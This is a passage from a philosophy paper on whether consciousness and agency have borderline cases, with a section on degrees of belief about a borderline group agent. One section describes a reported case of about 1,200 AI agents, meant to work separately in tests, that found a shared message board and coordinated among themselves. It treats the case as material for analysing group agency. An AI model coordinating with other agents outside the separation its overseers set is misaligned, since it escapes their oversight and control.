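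Line 4 is open to question. A dualist, who thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical, can agree that brain activity changes gradually as a person falls asleep, so describing a series in terms of brain activity is neutral on whether dualism is true. Antony could answer that the description still gives no reason to call the middle of the series borderline *conscious*, because we can't tell from the concept of consciousness which changes in the brain matter. Simon, who shares Antony's conclusion, has another worry. It might be part of our concept of consciousness that conscious beings are functionally complex, even if complexity is not enough for consciousness. Complexity, which comes in degrees, could then be the feature that line 1 requires.

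Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the argument concerns our concept of consciousness, which may be a poor guide to consciousness itself. In 1500, people might have thought that metals could be borderline cases of gold, while assuming that everything was definitely alive or definitely not. The truth turned out to be closer to the reverse, even though their words already referred to gold and living things. Perhaps we likewise understand consciousness well enough to pick it out but not to recognise its borderline cases.

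Antony allows for this possibility. An earlier paper, *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), argues only that if the concept is sharp and *also correct*, several familiar theories of consciousness are false. According to Schwitzgebel, Antony also suggests that our concept might become graded as science advances, as the concept of life did.

### Simon's argument from zombies

Simon's argument relies on zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically just like humans but without any experience. It has six steps:

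1. Every borderline case has a positive characterization, a description that would show any sufficiently competent speaker what makes it borderline.
2. Zombies are conceivable. So no purely physical or structural description, even combined with all the rules for using words, lets us rule out that everything is determinately a zombie.
3. A positive characterization of a borderline case of "conscious" would let us rule this out, because a borderline conscious creature is not determinately a zombie.
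4. So no purely physical or structural description is a positive characterization of such a case.
5. No other description is one either.
6. Therefore, "conscious" has no borderline cases.

Simon calls line 1 the Positive Characterization Thesis. Among ordinary European men, "5 feet 10 inches" is a positive characterization of a borderline case of "tall", but "borderline tall" is not, because someone who hears it learns that the man is a borderline case but not why.

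Line 4 excludes most of the examples in the literature, including fish, slugs, damaged brains and signals that only just reach enough of the brain. For line 5, Simon examines the remaining candidates and admits to having no general proof. One candidate is a creature that definitely feels either pain or nothing, though it is vague which. This doesn't solve the problem, because we would need a positive characterization of that case too. Another is the experience of drifting off to sleep, but any description of it is consistent with experience stopping at a sharp moment without anyone noticing.

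Many materialists resist the usual argument from zombies to dualism by accepting that zombies are conceivable but denying that this makes them possible. That reply doesn't work against Simon, who never claims that zombies are possible. Simon does allow an exception if Russellian monism is right. On that view, physics describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, and consciousness depends on matter's inner nature. We may then one day have concepts of this inner nature that let us describe borderline cases of consciousness.

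Line 1 is the premise to doubt. Schwitzgebel objects, as he does to Antony, that our inability to describe borderline cases gives little reason to think that there are none. Simon defends line 1 by arguing that competent speakers can in principle be sensitive to vagueness. But he distinguishes vagueness in this sense from indeterminacy in general. Some philosophers think it is indeterminate what "plus" refers to. If they are right, ordinary speakers have no way of noticing the indeterminacy, so Simon would call "plus" indeterminate but not vague.

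Someone could therefore accept all six steps and still hold that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a creature is conscious. Simon concedes that the argument does not rule this out, though he thinks most other known sources of indeterminacy do not apply here. Schwitzgebel's thesis is about indeterminacy from any source. If a case counts as borderline whenever it stays unclear to someone who knows all the ordinary facts, then "conscious" could have borderline cases that nobody can characterize in Simon's way.

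Schwitzgebel also mentions that Hall (2023), in *Is Consciousness Vague?*, criticizes Antony and Simon on different grounds, drawing mainly on the logic of vagueness and on how vagueness relates to claims of knowledge. The intuition that consciousness cannot be vague seems to be that there is nothing between having some experience and having none. Supervaluationists can agree, since they count "Either the snail is conscious or it is not" as true even if the snail is a borderline case, and so neither determinately conscious nor determinately not. So even if we know by reflection alone that there is no third option, we can't conclude from this that consciousness has no borderline cases.

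### Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline cases

These replies show at most that borderline consciousness is possible. Schwitzgebel believes in it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious things. He assumes what he calls mainstream naturalism, on which consciousness arises from biological or functional processes and is present in some things but not all.

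The first two options may still require a choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. If every electron is conscious, we can ask whether every pair of electrons is also a conscious system, and whether every scattered collection of particles is. Only someone who answers yes in every case, as Roelofs perhaps does, avoids drawing a line. Someone who denies that anything is conscious in the philosopher's sense will usually still want a word for what distinguishes a waking person from a stone, and the same choice arises for that word.

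Schwitzgebel rejects a sharp line because naturalistic theories base consciousness on things that vary by degree. On Dennett's theory of "fame in the brain", a mental state is conscious if enough other processes, such as speech and planning, have access to it. The theory doesn't specify exactly how many processes are enough, or how long they need access. Global workspace theories likewise don't specify exactly how widely or for how long information must be broadcast. Other theories require certain kinds of learning, but animals vary in how flexibly they learn and how long their memories last, and these theories don't specify exactly how much flexibility or retention is enough.

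A graded basis does not guarantee borderline cases of consciousness, since a sudden change could still occur at some point along the scale. Schwitzgebel considers whether consciousness might appear suddenly in a rich form or begin with the smallest possible amount.

### Sudden consciousness and the "luminous penny"

If rich experience appears all at once, either much else changes at the same moment or very little does. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that you can cut a block out of it or rest a coin on it. If consciousness were like this, we would expect memory, attention, behaviour and brain activity to change together whenever it began. Waking up changes many of these at about the same time, but it isn't the start of consciousness, because people are already conscious when they dream. Anaesthesia, fetal development and the range of animal species show no such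 sharp, simultaneous change.

If consciousness instead appeared suddenly while everything else changed slowly, it would have little connection with the processes that are supposed to produce it, or with the reports and brain measurements that scientists use to detect it. It would also hardly affect what anyone does.

This argument is against the claim that borderline cases are *never* possible. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions in the brain may be common and important. But even freezing takes a little time, and so does any ordinary change in a brain. A transition without even a millisecond of unclarity would have to be sharper than the process that causes it.

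The other possibility is that consciousness starts with almost nothing, which avoids these problems. Having a single penny is definitely different from having no money, even if the penny buys hardly anything. Perhaps a sea anemone likewise has a flicker of experience, while an electron has none. Schwitzgebel calls this flicker a "luminous penny". One can picture it by imagining one's field of vision shrinking to a grey dot that then goes out.

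It is hard to find an animal whose whole experience could be as simple as the luminous penny, a single dot. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably experiences more than one dot. Ants and snails also have fairly rich senses. The same reasoning led the philosopher David Chalmers to suggest that the simplest experience belongs to something as simple as a thermostat. A defender of the luminous penny must either attribute consciousness to things almost that simple or accept that an animal can take in a great deal through its senses and experience only a dot.

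The second choice is less strange than it sounds. When an image appears for about 30 milliseconds before another image masks it, people usually do not report seeing it, but it can still affect their later behavior. A lizard might therefore process much more than it experiences. It would still be surprising if any animal's experience were as simple as experience can be.

People may have borderline consciousness of images shown very briefly. At 200 milliseconds most people see the image, and at somewhat shorter durations they are often unsure. If consciousness is closely tied to what people can report, an image they can report when asked in one way but not in another may be a borderline case. Schwitzgebel claims only that borderline cases are likely to occur somewhere, and doesn't insist on this or any other example.

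A critic could reply that we can rank bald men by how close they are to not being bald, but we don't seem able to rank conscious states by how close they are to not being conscious. Schwitzgebel suggests that "conscious" might be like "vehicle", whose familiar instances all seem equally clear. Alternatively, states that are less vivid, or that less of the brain can use, may be nearer the borderline. He prefers not to rely on this alternative, which would need an argument that a dim experience is closer to no experience in the relevant sense.

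### Papineau on what "conscious" refers to

Papineau also thinks it can be indeterminate whether something is conscious, but for a different reason. In his view, "conscious" could refer to any of several material properties, such as a type of brain state or the functional role that this state plays in humans. These properties always occur together in ordinary people, so our use of the word doesn't determine which one it refers to.

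Suppose a silicon machine had the same functional organisation as a human brain. It would be conscious if "conscious" referred to the functional property, but not if it referred to the biological one. Papineau would say there is no fact about which answer is right, even if the machine clearly has the functional property and lacks the biological one. But he adds that "It is not vague how it is for the doppelgänger himself". Schwitzgebel finds this remark unclear, and it is hard to see how nothing could be vague for the machine if it is indeterminate whether there is anything it is like to be it.

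Papineau and Simon both think that our ways of thinking about experience have few connections with our physical vocabulary. Simon infers from this that no physical description could show a case to be borderline, while Papineau infers that nothing settles which physical property we are thinking about. In *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), Antony finds several problems with Papineau's argument and concludes that it fails.

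Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is indeterminate in this way. He thinks the word picks out an obvious property that pains, sights and passing thoughts share, even though we don't know what that property is made of. His argument requires only in-betweenness, where it is unsettled how much of a property is enough. If Papineau is also right, each candidate property probably comes in degrees, so each will have its own borderline cases.

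### Replacing a brain with silicon

Borderline consciousness also affects an argument about whether machines can be conscious. Chalmers's fading qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience) aims to show that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Chalmers imagines Dave, who is watching a loud and colourful basketball game, and Robot, whose silicon parts do everything that Dave's neurons do. A series of cases connects them, in which silicon replaces one more neuron at each step. The argument runs as follows:

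1. Suppose that Dave is conscious and Robot is not.
2. Then, along the series, Dave's vivid experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
3. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because one neuron could not make so great a difference.
4. It doesn't fade gradually, because someone in the middle would be badly wrong about his own experience.
5. Therefore, if Dave is conscious, so is Robot.

To support line 4, Chalmers describes Joe, who is halfway along the series. If experience fades, Joe sees dull pink and brown where Dave sees bright red and yellow, and hears the roaring crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe's parts work just as Dave's do, so he says that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud. On a functional account of belief, he also believes it.

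Mogensen (2025) answers in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that line 2 leaves out a third possibility. It may be indeterminate whether Joe has the same vivid experience as Dave, but determinate that he has no other experience. Nothing fades, because Joe never has a dull experience that he mistakes for a bright one. There is also no step at which it is true that one person has the vivid experience and the next doesn't. If truth comes in degrees, "He has Dave's experience" becomes slightly less true with each new piece of silicon.

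Mogensen needs a theory on which consciousness could work this way. Suppose each experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, as water has to be H₂O. Replacing neurons would then leave the pattern intact but gradually make it unclear whether the thing that has the pattern is still a brain. The pattern must belong to the brain as a whole, because if separate groups of neurons produced separate parts of the experience, replacing one group might remove the colours and leave the sound, and Joe would have a degraded experience.

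This version of the reply assumes that some statements about borderline cases have no truth value. Epistemicists, who think that one replacement does end the experience even though nobody can know which, would reject that assumption. Mogensen argues that one can also answer Chalmers without it. Supervaluationists can use the reply, but they must still accept that some replacement ends the experience, even though it isn't true of any particular replacement that it does. Chalmers objects to sudden disappearance because it would require an arbitrary break in the laws of nature, but an unclear boundary to the word "brain" requires no such break. Still, those who find a borderline conscious fish unintelligible will think the same of Joe. Even if Mogensen is right that Chalmers's argument fails, silicon systems might still be conscious.

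### Giving up naturalism

Schwitzgebel recognises that his argument can be reversed. If naturalism implies borderline consciousness, and borderline consciousness is impossible, then naturalism is false. Philip Goff and Tye both arrive at forms of panpsychism, the view that consciousness, or something like it, is a basic feature of matter.

As Schwitzgebel explains it, Goff's argument starts from the claim that attending to an experience in the right way reveals its essence. If vagueness is a matter of language and "conscious" is vague, then anyone who fully grasps what consciousness is should be able to work out the word's admissible precisifications by reflection. But reflection doesn't seem to reveal any, and Goff finds borderline consciousness inconceivable. Since he also wants to avoid a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems, he concludes that consciousness is everywhere.

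Schwitzgebel replies that someone can know a thing's essence without knowing its borderline cases. For example, someone may know that gold is the element with 79 protons but not know what to call an atom with one proton held at some intermediate distance from the rest. Most naturalists would also deny that introspection reveals the essence of experience, since we can't learn about neurons by introspecting. Attending closely to clear experiences may also be a poor way to learn about borderline ones, which could be rare or occur only in other animals.

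*Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) notes that Tye had earlier defended the view that consciousness is vague. He now thinks that the following four claims are all plausible but cannot all be true:

1. If consciousness is physical, it has borderline cases.
2. Consciousness has no borderline cases.
3. If consciousness is not physical, it appeared suddenly and without explanation at some point in evolution.
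4. It did not appear in that way.

To support the first claim, Tye considers the theory that consciousness is a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the brain. It would be arbitrary to identify consciousness with a rhythm of exactly 40 cycles per second rather than 40.0001, but a rhythm of *about* 40 has borderline cases. The same problem arises for the other physical candidates.

Tye rejects the third claim. He proposes that the smallest parts of matter have always had a basic feature he calls consciousness*, which is either present or absent. A state is conscious if it has this feature and also represents something, as an experience of red represents red. What a state represents can be indeterminate, but not whether it has consciousness*. Particles pass the feature on to a brain state when that state is definitely part of the brain's global workspace. Tye compares this to a nightclub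 that admits only good-looking people and turns away borderline cases, so everyone is either inside or outside.

In the nightclub, a doorman decides each case, but nothing in nature plays that role, and "definitely part of the workspace" may itself be vague. If it is vague, whether a brain state has received consciousness* will sometimes be unsettled. If it isn't, a tiny increase in broadcasting can turn consciousness on in a brain, which is close to the sudden change that Tye wanted to avoid. According to Schwitzgebel, Tye accepted in his 2021 book that it can be indeterminate whether an animal is conscious, and kept only consciousness* sharp. That version avoids the problem but gives up the claim that an animal is always definitely conscious or definitely not.

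Opponents of borderline consciousness can still reject the comparison between their view and people's past mistakes about gold. Tye points out that we can imagine discovering that gold is not yellow, but we cannot imagine a borderline experience. He thinks we know by reflection alone that there are no borderline experiences, just as we know that no surface is red and green all over. He also argues that if scientists replaced our concept of consciousness with a vaguer one, they would be talking about something else. Schwitzgebel's explanation of why we cannot imagine borderline experience weakens this case, but it doesn't refute someone who believes that reflection gives direct knowledge of what experience is.

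Someone who holds that consciousness cannot be vague has to give up more than materialism. Antony's 2006 argument also applies to forms of dualism on which consciousness accompanies complex physical or functional states, since those states have borderline cases too. A dualist could propose a law of nature with an exact threshold, and it would not be absurd for the threshold to be unexplained, because physics already contains several unexplained numbers. But the law would have to specify an exact arrangement of particles, because neurons and broadcasting have no exact boundaries. A brain that differed from that arrangement in the position of one particle might then have no experience at all.

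## Whether those arguments carry over to agency

The arguments against borderline consciousness depend on how we think about experience, and we think about agency differently. So they don't show that the hundred warehouse agents at c = 50 must be either definitely a group agent or definitely not one.

### Describing a borderline agent from outside

According to Schwitzgebel, we cannot imagine borderline consciousness because we try to imagine it from the inside. But we can imagine agency from the outside, by picturing how something behaves in different situations, much as we can picture a man losing his hair.

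Suppose a microbe swims in short straight runs and turns at random between them. It turns less often if the water has become more sugary over the past three seconds, so it tends to drift towards sugar. The chemical trace that the earlier water left in the microbe is a little like a representation, and the drift is a little like pursuing a goal. But the microbe responds to nothing else, and it will swim into fatally hot water if there is sugar there. It seems to fall between the sunflower and the table-tidying robot by List and Pettit's conditions. It would be a clearer case of an agent if it also responded to heat and acid, and a less clear one if its memory were shorter.

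Groups can be in-between cases in the same way. Pettit holds that a group agent needs an authorised spokesperson, or a voice that its members construct, so that it can make and honour commitments. Suppose the tenants of thirty flats have a spokeswoman, and about two-thirds of the time they do what she has agreed with the landlord. Their association corrects its list of repairs when a tenant brings photographs, but ignores the landlord's surveyor. It kept its aim of lower heating charges when half the tenants moved out, but forgot its plan for a new lift. Its sensitivity to evidence, the stability of its goals and its members' joint control over what happens are all middling, and each could be slightly greater or smaller.

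These descriptions supply the kind of gradually changing feature that Antony could not find for consciousness, and they show what makes each case borderline, as Simon requires. Neither having a three-second memory nor following a spokeswoman two-thirds of the time implies being an agent. On List and Pettit's account, agency consists of functional features like these, so we can see from the concept itself why they matter.

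People who disagree about what agency is may still share a concept of it, but that concept is less neutral between theories than the concept of consciousness. Someone who wonders whether a stone has experiences may have a strange theory, but someone who calls a stone an agent while agreeing that it never pursues anything seems not to understand the word. Velasquez keeps the functional requirements for agency and adds consciousness to them.

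A subtler worry is that words such as "goal" and "evidence" already presuppose an agent. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs defines belief, desire and intention in terms of one another. To desire something, for example, is to be disposed to intend whatever one believes will bring it about. It may therefore be impossible to add desires to a system first and beliefs later. But the dispositions can all become stronger together, and in the microbe's case we can describe them using only sugar levels and how often it turns.

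Simon's argument also needs zombies to be conceivable. The equivalent for agency would be a group that works exactly like a group agent but isn't one. On a functional account this is a contradiction, like a machine that does everything a clock does but isn't a clock. A full description of how groups work therefore can't leave open the possibility that they are all non-agents.

Goff's argument assumes that attending to an experience reveals its essence. People have a sense of agency, a feeling of being the source of what they do, but it is a poor guide to where agency lies. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes Kira, an administrator in a university's diversity office who spends most of her days on emails, meetings and reports. She signs documents that put the university's policies into effect, but feels powerless and cut off from the goals that drew her to the job.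 Her sense of agency fades even as the university, which is an agent on this view, acts partly through her.

Goff and Tye avoid borderline consciousness by turning to panpsychism. The same move for agency would imply that electrons are agents and that the passengers on a bus together form an agent. Few people would accept that to keep "agent" precise.

### If only conscious things are agents

None of this will persuade someone who agrees with Velasquez that only conscious minds literally have intentions. If an agent must be conscious, a group could work exactly like an agent without being one, and Simon's argument applies again. Velasquez's view also depends on tying agency to intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers long used "agency" mostly for the capacity to act intentionally, but that many have recently resisted equating the two.

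Even if consciousness is all-or-nothing and every agent must have it, agency can still be vague. A newborn baby definitely feels hunger, but it is unclear whether she yet pursues goals based on how she takes the world to be. Requiring consciousness would rule out every nonconscious thing, but it would not settle the unclear cases among conscious beings. It would make "agent" sharp only if consciousness were also enough for agency, and a creature that felt warmth but never did anything would hardly be an agent.

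If a group must itself be conscious to be an agent, the hundred warehouse agents are probably never a group agent, and neither is any company. If only its members must be conscious, the garden group easily meets that requirement, and whether it is an agent is as unclear as before.

Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, rejects the requirement by distinguishing three kinds of point of view. A phenomenological point of view is one from which someone has experiences. A bodily point of view is one from which an animal perceives and moves. A deliberative point of view is all the considerations that an agent takes into account together when deciding what to do. Rovane argues that a group can have a deliberative point of view without having a single consciousness, and that one consciousness can contain more than one deliberative point of view. Her example is a student who lives in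 a very traditional immigrant home in New York, attends an elite high school, and may reason from different commitments in each place. Velasquez could reply that the student is one agent with conflicting commitments, and that the group's "point of view" is only a figure of speech. But he would then have to say what the group lacks besides consciousness, and if it lacks nothing else, the dispute is about what "agent" means.

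### Processes that sustain one another

Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, proposes a non-mental condition for agency, that an agent must make itself an individual distinct from its surroundings. A system does this by being both operationally closed and precarious. It is operationally closed if its processes produce and sustain one another, as a plant's roots, stem and leaves do. It is precarious if each process would stop or run down without the others. A crystal is closed but not precarious, because once formed it persists without doing anything.

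To be an agent, a system must also act on its surroundings and have goals or norms, but these can be very simple. Lewis-Martin therefore counts bacteria and plants as agents, so the microbe above would be a clear case. The account gives these verdicts on groups:

| Case | If one part stopped, would the rest run down? | Group agent? |
|---|---|---|
| John and Jane agree to paint their house | No, Jane could carry on alone | No |
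| John books jobs for a painting firm and Jane paints | Yes, the firm would go out of business | Yes |
| People on a beach form a chain to save a swimmer | Yes, the chain would break | Yes |
| A university | Yes, teaching needs staff, students and administration | Yes |

Pettit says the rescue chain isn't a group agent, but Lewis-Martin counts it as one. Lewis-Martin thinks it is arbitrary to require that a group last beyond a single task, since different agents exist on different timescales.

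Lewis-Martin presents the account as a non-arbitrary way to separate group agents from mere collectives, but admits that the line between them is "rather thin". The line is also blurred, because processes can depend on one another to different degrees. If Jane found one in ten of her painting jobs herself and John booked the rest, she would soon be out of business without him, but if she found nine in ten, she would hardly notice if he stopped. Between these cases, it is sometimes unclear whether her painting depends on John's bookings. The speed of the decline matters too, since a university might survive a week without its payroll office but not a year.

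We could make the condition exact, but only by accepting implausible results. If any dependence at all is enough, John and Jane's agreement to paint their house makes them a group agent when his company keeps her working ten minutes longer. If each process must stop the moment another does, universities don't meet the condition. Precariousness has the same problem. A dried seed can last for years with its processes almost stopped, and it is hard to say whether it is sustaining itself, like a plant, or merely persisting, like a crystal.

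On this account, c leaves something out in the warehouse case. Suppose there are two sets of a hundred agents, and each set settles all its decisions jointly. In one set, each agent could make all its own decisions if the shared procedure broke down. In the other, the agents have lost the software for deciding alone, so they would stop. Only the second set clearly depends on its shared procedure. A designer could restore that software for one kind of decision at a time, creating a new sorites series in which c stays at 100.

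### A commitment to being rational

Rovane's own condition for agency is a more promising source of a sharp cutoff. In *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* (2017), she holds that there is an agent wherever there is a commitment to rational unity. That commitment means trying to resolve conflicts between beliefs, accept what follows from them, order preferences without cycles, and act on a judgment of what is best, all things considered.

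Rovane's example of a group agent is a philosophy department designing a doctoral programme. When her department at Columbia did this, its members disagreed about whether to require foreign languages, logic, history and examinations. If they had voted on each requirement separately, the results might not have formed a coherent programme, and a student who asked for the reasons could have learned only how the votes went. They could instead pool everyone's considerations and work out what they supported overall. Rovane wanted no requirement except the dissertation, but she could still help to weigh reasons that she would have ignored if she had been choosing alone. The resulting decision would come from the department's point of view rather than any individual member's.

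An agent can fall far short of being rational as long as it accepts the standard and is prepared to criticise itself for failing. This suggests that rationality comes in degrees while the commitment to it is either present or absent. If so, a very disorganised department could be a clear case of an agent, while a perfectly consistent set of independent professors would not be one.

But people seem to acquire the commitment gradually. Rovane says each human being starts life as a "wanton", moved by the desires of the moment, and leaves this condition gradually. The first projects that require a person to think ahead cover only small parts of a life, and projects differ in how much unity they need. It would be surprising if there were an exact day on which a child first had the commitment.

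In groups, the commitment also depends on many people. Rovane describes how Robert Oppenheimer told the scientists of the Manhattan Project to work out together what all their findings implied, rather than come to joint meetings with their conclusions ready. Suppose that in a department of twenty, twelve members follow this advice and eight come to meetings to win the argument. The department may be committed to deciding as one, or twelve of its members may merely wish it were. It would seem clearly committed if nineteen members followed the advice, and clearly not committed if only one did.

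Rovane could reply that a commitment concerns what one ought to do by one's own lights, not how one tends to behave, so gradual changes in behaviour need not make the commitment gradual. But something about the department's members must make it true that the department has taken on the commitment. If one member changing their mind can do this, the boundary is as hard to explain as an epistemicist's cutoff. Rovane also writes that the further a group's workings are from her account, the less clear our grounds for counting it as an agent, which is compatible with either a hidden cutoff or a vague boundary.

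### Agency without an ideal

Rovane explains agency by an ideal that real agents only approximate. If that ideal were clear, one could at least draw a sharp line by saying that, strictly speaking, only a perfect agent is an agent. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, argues that there is no coherent ideal agent.

Millgram emphasises the ability to stay on course. Wind or children may stop a ball kicked across a car park, but a person walking to her car will go round the children and reach it. Agents must also resist reasons to give up, such as the urgent tasks that could keep filling a day off. But whatever keeps an agent on course in one environment can fail in another. A social climber who cares only about his rank at court has nothing left to pursue after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. Someone who lives by careful plans does well in a stable society but badly in a failed state.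 Someone who does more of whatever feels good can adapt when old goals become pointless, but may become addicted to a drug.

An ideal agent would have to keep pursuing its mission in every environment, so it would have to keep changing how it makes decisions. Millgram argues that we do not understand what this would involve. If an agent has a stake in its mission through its goals, and then turns into a kind of agent without goals, it is unclear what keeps it attached to the mission, or whether it still has the same one. Millgram concludes that we should study each limited form of agency in the environments that suit it, and stop treating these forms as defective versions of a perfect one.

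This removes the most obvious place for a sharp upper boundary and makes it harder to believe in a single scale of distance from perfection, though it doesn't show that "agent" is vague, and Millgram doesn't claim that it does. The garden group might keep pursuing its goals through a drought but break up over money, while another group might do the opposite. One could still define a perfect agent for a particular environment, such as a program that never fails to keep a certain warehouse stocked, but a standard that demanding would exclude every human being and every company.

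### The argument about free will

A more direct argument for vagueness comes from the debate about free will. In *“Free Will” is Vague*, Amaya argues in two steps that the word "free" has borderline cases when applied to decisions and actions.

The first step is that the conditions for a free decision come in degrees. On one view, a free decision requires the ability to do otherwise, which is weaker in someone with a strong compulsion than in someone with good self-control. On another, it requires the ability to respond to moral reasons, and some people can respond to more of these reasons than other people can.

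The second step is that nothing marks the exact degree required. One could measure how responsive someone is by the proportion of possible situations in which she would act on the relevant reasons, but there is no principled way to choose the required proportion. Even where an exact scale exists, no point on it seems important enough to be the cutoff. Amaya quotes the philosopher John Fischer, who thinks our status as agents should not depend on whether the laws of nature involve probabilities of 0.99 or 1.

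Both steps carry over to agency. Flexibility, sensitivity to evidence and joint control come in degrees, and there is no principled reason why the table-tidying robot must cope with exactly seventeen kinds of situation to count as an agent. Amaya's reply to a common objection also carries over. The objection is that a condition can come in degrees even if what depends on it does not. College applicants may be better or worse qualified, but nobody who gets in is more admitted than anyone else. Amaya replies that this requires a threshold, which can itself be vague. All adults may be equally adults, although it is vague when a child becomes one. So even if every group agent is equally an agent, it can be vague which groups are agents.

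Amaya nevertheless treats the difference between actions and mere behaviour as categorical, unlike the difference between free and unfree actions. Someone could use this to argue that agency is sharp even if freedom is not. But Amaya gives no argument for the contrast, and another example in the paper counts against it. Peter van Inwagen compares a driver who pulls away at a green light while thinking about lunch with an official who agonises for thirty seconds before taking a bribe. The official makes a choice and the driver probably doesn't, but van Inwagen doubts that there is a sharp line between choosing and acting automatically. Shifting in one's chair seems to be a similar case between acting automatically and not acting at all. The difference between actions and mere behaviour may be one of kind and still have unclear cases, like the difference between vehicles and other things.

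An epistemicist can accept that there is no principled threshold for agency and still hold that there is an arbitrary one that nobody can know. Amaya's argument therefore supports the claim that "agent" has borderline cases, but it doesn't establish what a borderline case is.

### A third category

Some groups may seem in-between because they are clear cases of something else. Orange lies between red and yellow, but a ripe orange is clearly orange, not a borderline case of red or yellow. Roelofs proposes a category of this kind between aggregates and group agents.

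Suppose five friends would all like to go to a bar together, but none of them knows that the others want to, so they all stay at home. They share a desire but cannot act on it as a group. Roelofs argues that people can act on a shared desire as a group if they know what the others want and believe, can settle on a plan, and have enough incentive to do their parts. A village of a hundred people who talk often and care about one another may meet all three conditions without any formal institutions. If its people also agree about many things, Roelofs calls the village "quasi-agential".

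Such a village often behaves like an agent, since its people tend to do together whatever their shared beliefs and desires recommend. But it falls short because nothing makes its shared beliefs consistent, and it has no view where its people disagree. Reducing one problem makes the other worse. If a majority is enough for a shared belief, the village will have more beliefs, but they may contradict one another, as the warehouse agents' separate votes about the carrier did. Requiring unanimity reduces the contradictions but also leaves the village with fewer beliefs.

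Roelofs contrasts quasi-agential groups with Pettit's "embryonic" group agents, groups it is useful to treat as agents in the hope that they will become agents. A village can be quasi-agential regardless of how anyone treats it. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* also treats acting together and acting as a group agent as different kinds of activity, and casts doubt on whether one theory can cover both. Some groups do both at once. In the 1991–92 season, the Chicago Bulls players acted together as a close-knit team, while the organisation made brand deals and issued press releases as a corporation. Someone unsure whether the Bulls were a group agent might have been thinking of both activities.

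This third category removes some apparent borderline cases but creates new ones. The village might appoint a clerk to find contradictions in its decisions and have the villagers resolve them, one subject at a time. At some point the village would become a group agent, but it seems no easier to say when. The boundary with aggregates is unclear too, because people can know one another's minds, coordinate and cooperate to different extents. The garden group may be as unclear a case of a quasi-agential group as of an agent.

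### An organisation of AI agents

A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell a third category from a borderline case. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately during tests at OpenAI, but found a message board they could all use and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Nobody had given these agents rules for working together, so they developed their own. They used agreed markers to claim a shared resource or pause an operation. Some became coordinators, others recruited agents for particular jobs, and agents often delegated the assignments they received. One early coordinator handed a dossier of accumulated work to a successor. Projects, assignments and conventions continued after the individual agents behind them disappeared. When one agent hesitated over keeping a promise to the group, another asked it to follow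 through.

Grinbaum calls this collective "the Board" and attributes to it "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The Board's membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. Only the last is a strong reason to deny that it was a group agent, since companies also change their staff and it can be unclear who belongs to them.

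The theories above give mixed results for the Board. It met List and Pettit's conditions only in part, because it had a common record and projects that outlasted particular agents but apparently no way of reconciling those projects with one another. Some agents treated the collective's interests as reasons to act but others disobeyed, so it is doubtful that the Board as a whole had anything like the commitment to deciding as one that Rovane describes. On Lewis-Martin's account, whether the Board was an agent depends on how far the agents' activities would have declined without one another. The Board comes closest to Roelofs's quasi-agential groups, since the agents could learn one another's aims, coordinate and press one another to cooperate. But Roelofs also requires wide agreement, and it is unclear how much these agents agreed.

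Some of this doubt is ordinary ignorance. The records are unusually complete, but there are so many that investigators relied partly on AI systems to read them, and Grinbaum leaves open how representative the selected exchanges are. A full analysis might reveal an unnoticed decision procedure, or show that most agents paid little attention to the Board. If it instead confirmed the present picture, the Board could be either a clear case of a third kind of group or a borderline group agent. To decide which, besides studying the Board, we would have to know whether many other groups work in the same distinctive way or whether groups just vary smoothly in how organised they are.

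The conventions that gave the Board its authority emerged through many small exchanges, after the first message on the main board. That message was a request for help, and a less popular message board already existed when it was posted. Someone retelling the story might still present the message as the founding of the group. Grinbaum calls this kind of retelling a "Hermon moment", after the mountain on which fallen angels swear an oath in an ancient Jewish text.

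## What to believe and do about a borderline agent

Someone who knows everything about a group may still have to decide whether to treat it as an agent. Suppose a builder plans to close a road that the hundred warehouses use. She has promised to compensate every agent whose plans the closure upsets, and promised her investors to pay nobody else. She has already paid each of the hundred agents, who are at c = 53, and must now decide whether to pay the group as well. Not paying the group breaks the first promise if it is an agent, and paying it breaks the second if it is not. She rates the first breach as 30 on a scale of badness and the second as 10.

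If she cared only about things like late deliveries, she could predict them from the procedure's settings without asking whether the group is an agent. The question matters because her promise contains the word "agent". Williams points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that promises can turn vagueness in almost any sentence into vagueness about what someone ought to do.

### How confident she should be

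An epistemicist would tell her that the group either is or is not an agent, and that she doesn't know which. If she spreads her confidence evenly over the 21 possible cutoffs from 43 to 63, she should be 11/21 confident that the group is an agent, because 11 of those cutoffs are at 53 or below. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds this picture of borderline cases "beyond belief". Some questions about the inside of a black hole have answers that nobody could ever learn, but whether a moderately rich man is rich doesn't seem to be that kind of question.

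On Smith's view, the builder should also be 11/21 confident, even though nothing is hidden from her. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, describes the view as the claim that a person's degree of belief in a sentence should equal its expected truth value. The builder knows that "The hundred are a group agent" is true to degree 11/21, so her confidence should be 11/21. If she thought c was equally likely to be 53 or 58, she would average 11/21 and 16/21 and be about 64% confident, which would reflect both her ignorance of c and the vagueness of "agent".

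If truth is supertruth, however, neither "The group is an agent" nor "The group is not an agent" is true at c = 53. Williams argues that nobody should have any confidence in a sentence they know to be untrue. If so, the builder should reject both sentences, giving each a confidence of 0. She can still be certain that the group either is an agent or is not, because supervaluationists keep this law of classical logic without holding that every sentence is true or false (Field 1998). But giving the either-or sentence a confidence of 1 when each half gets 0 breaks the ordinary rules of probability.

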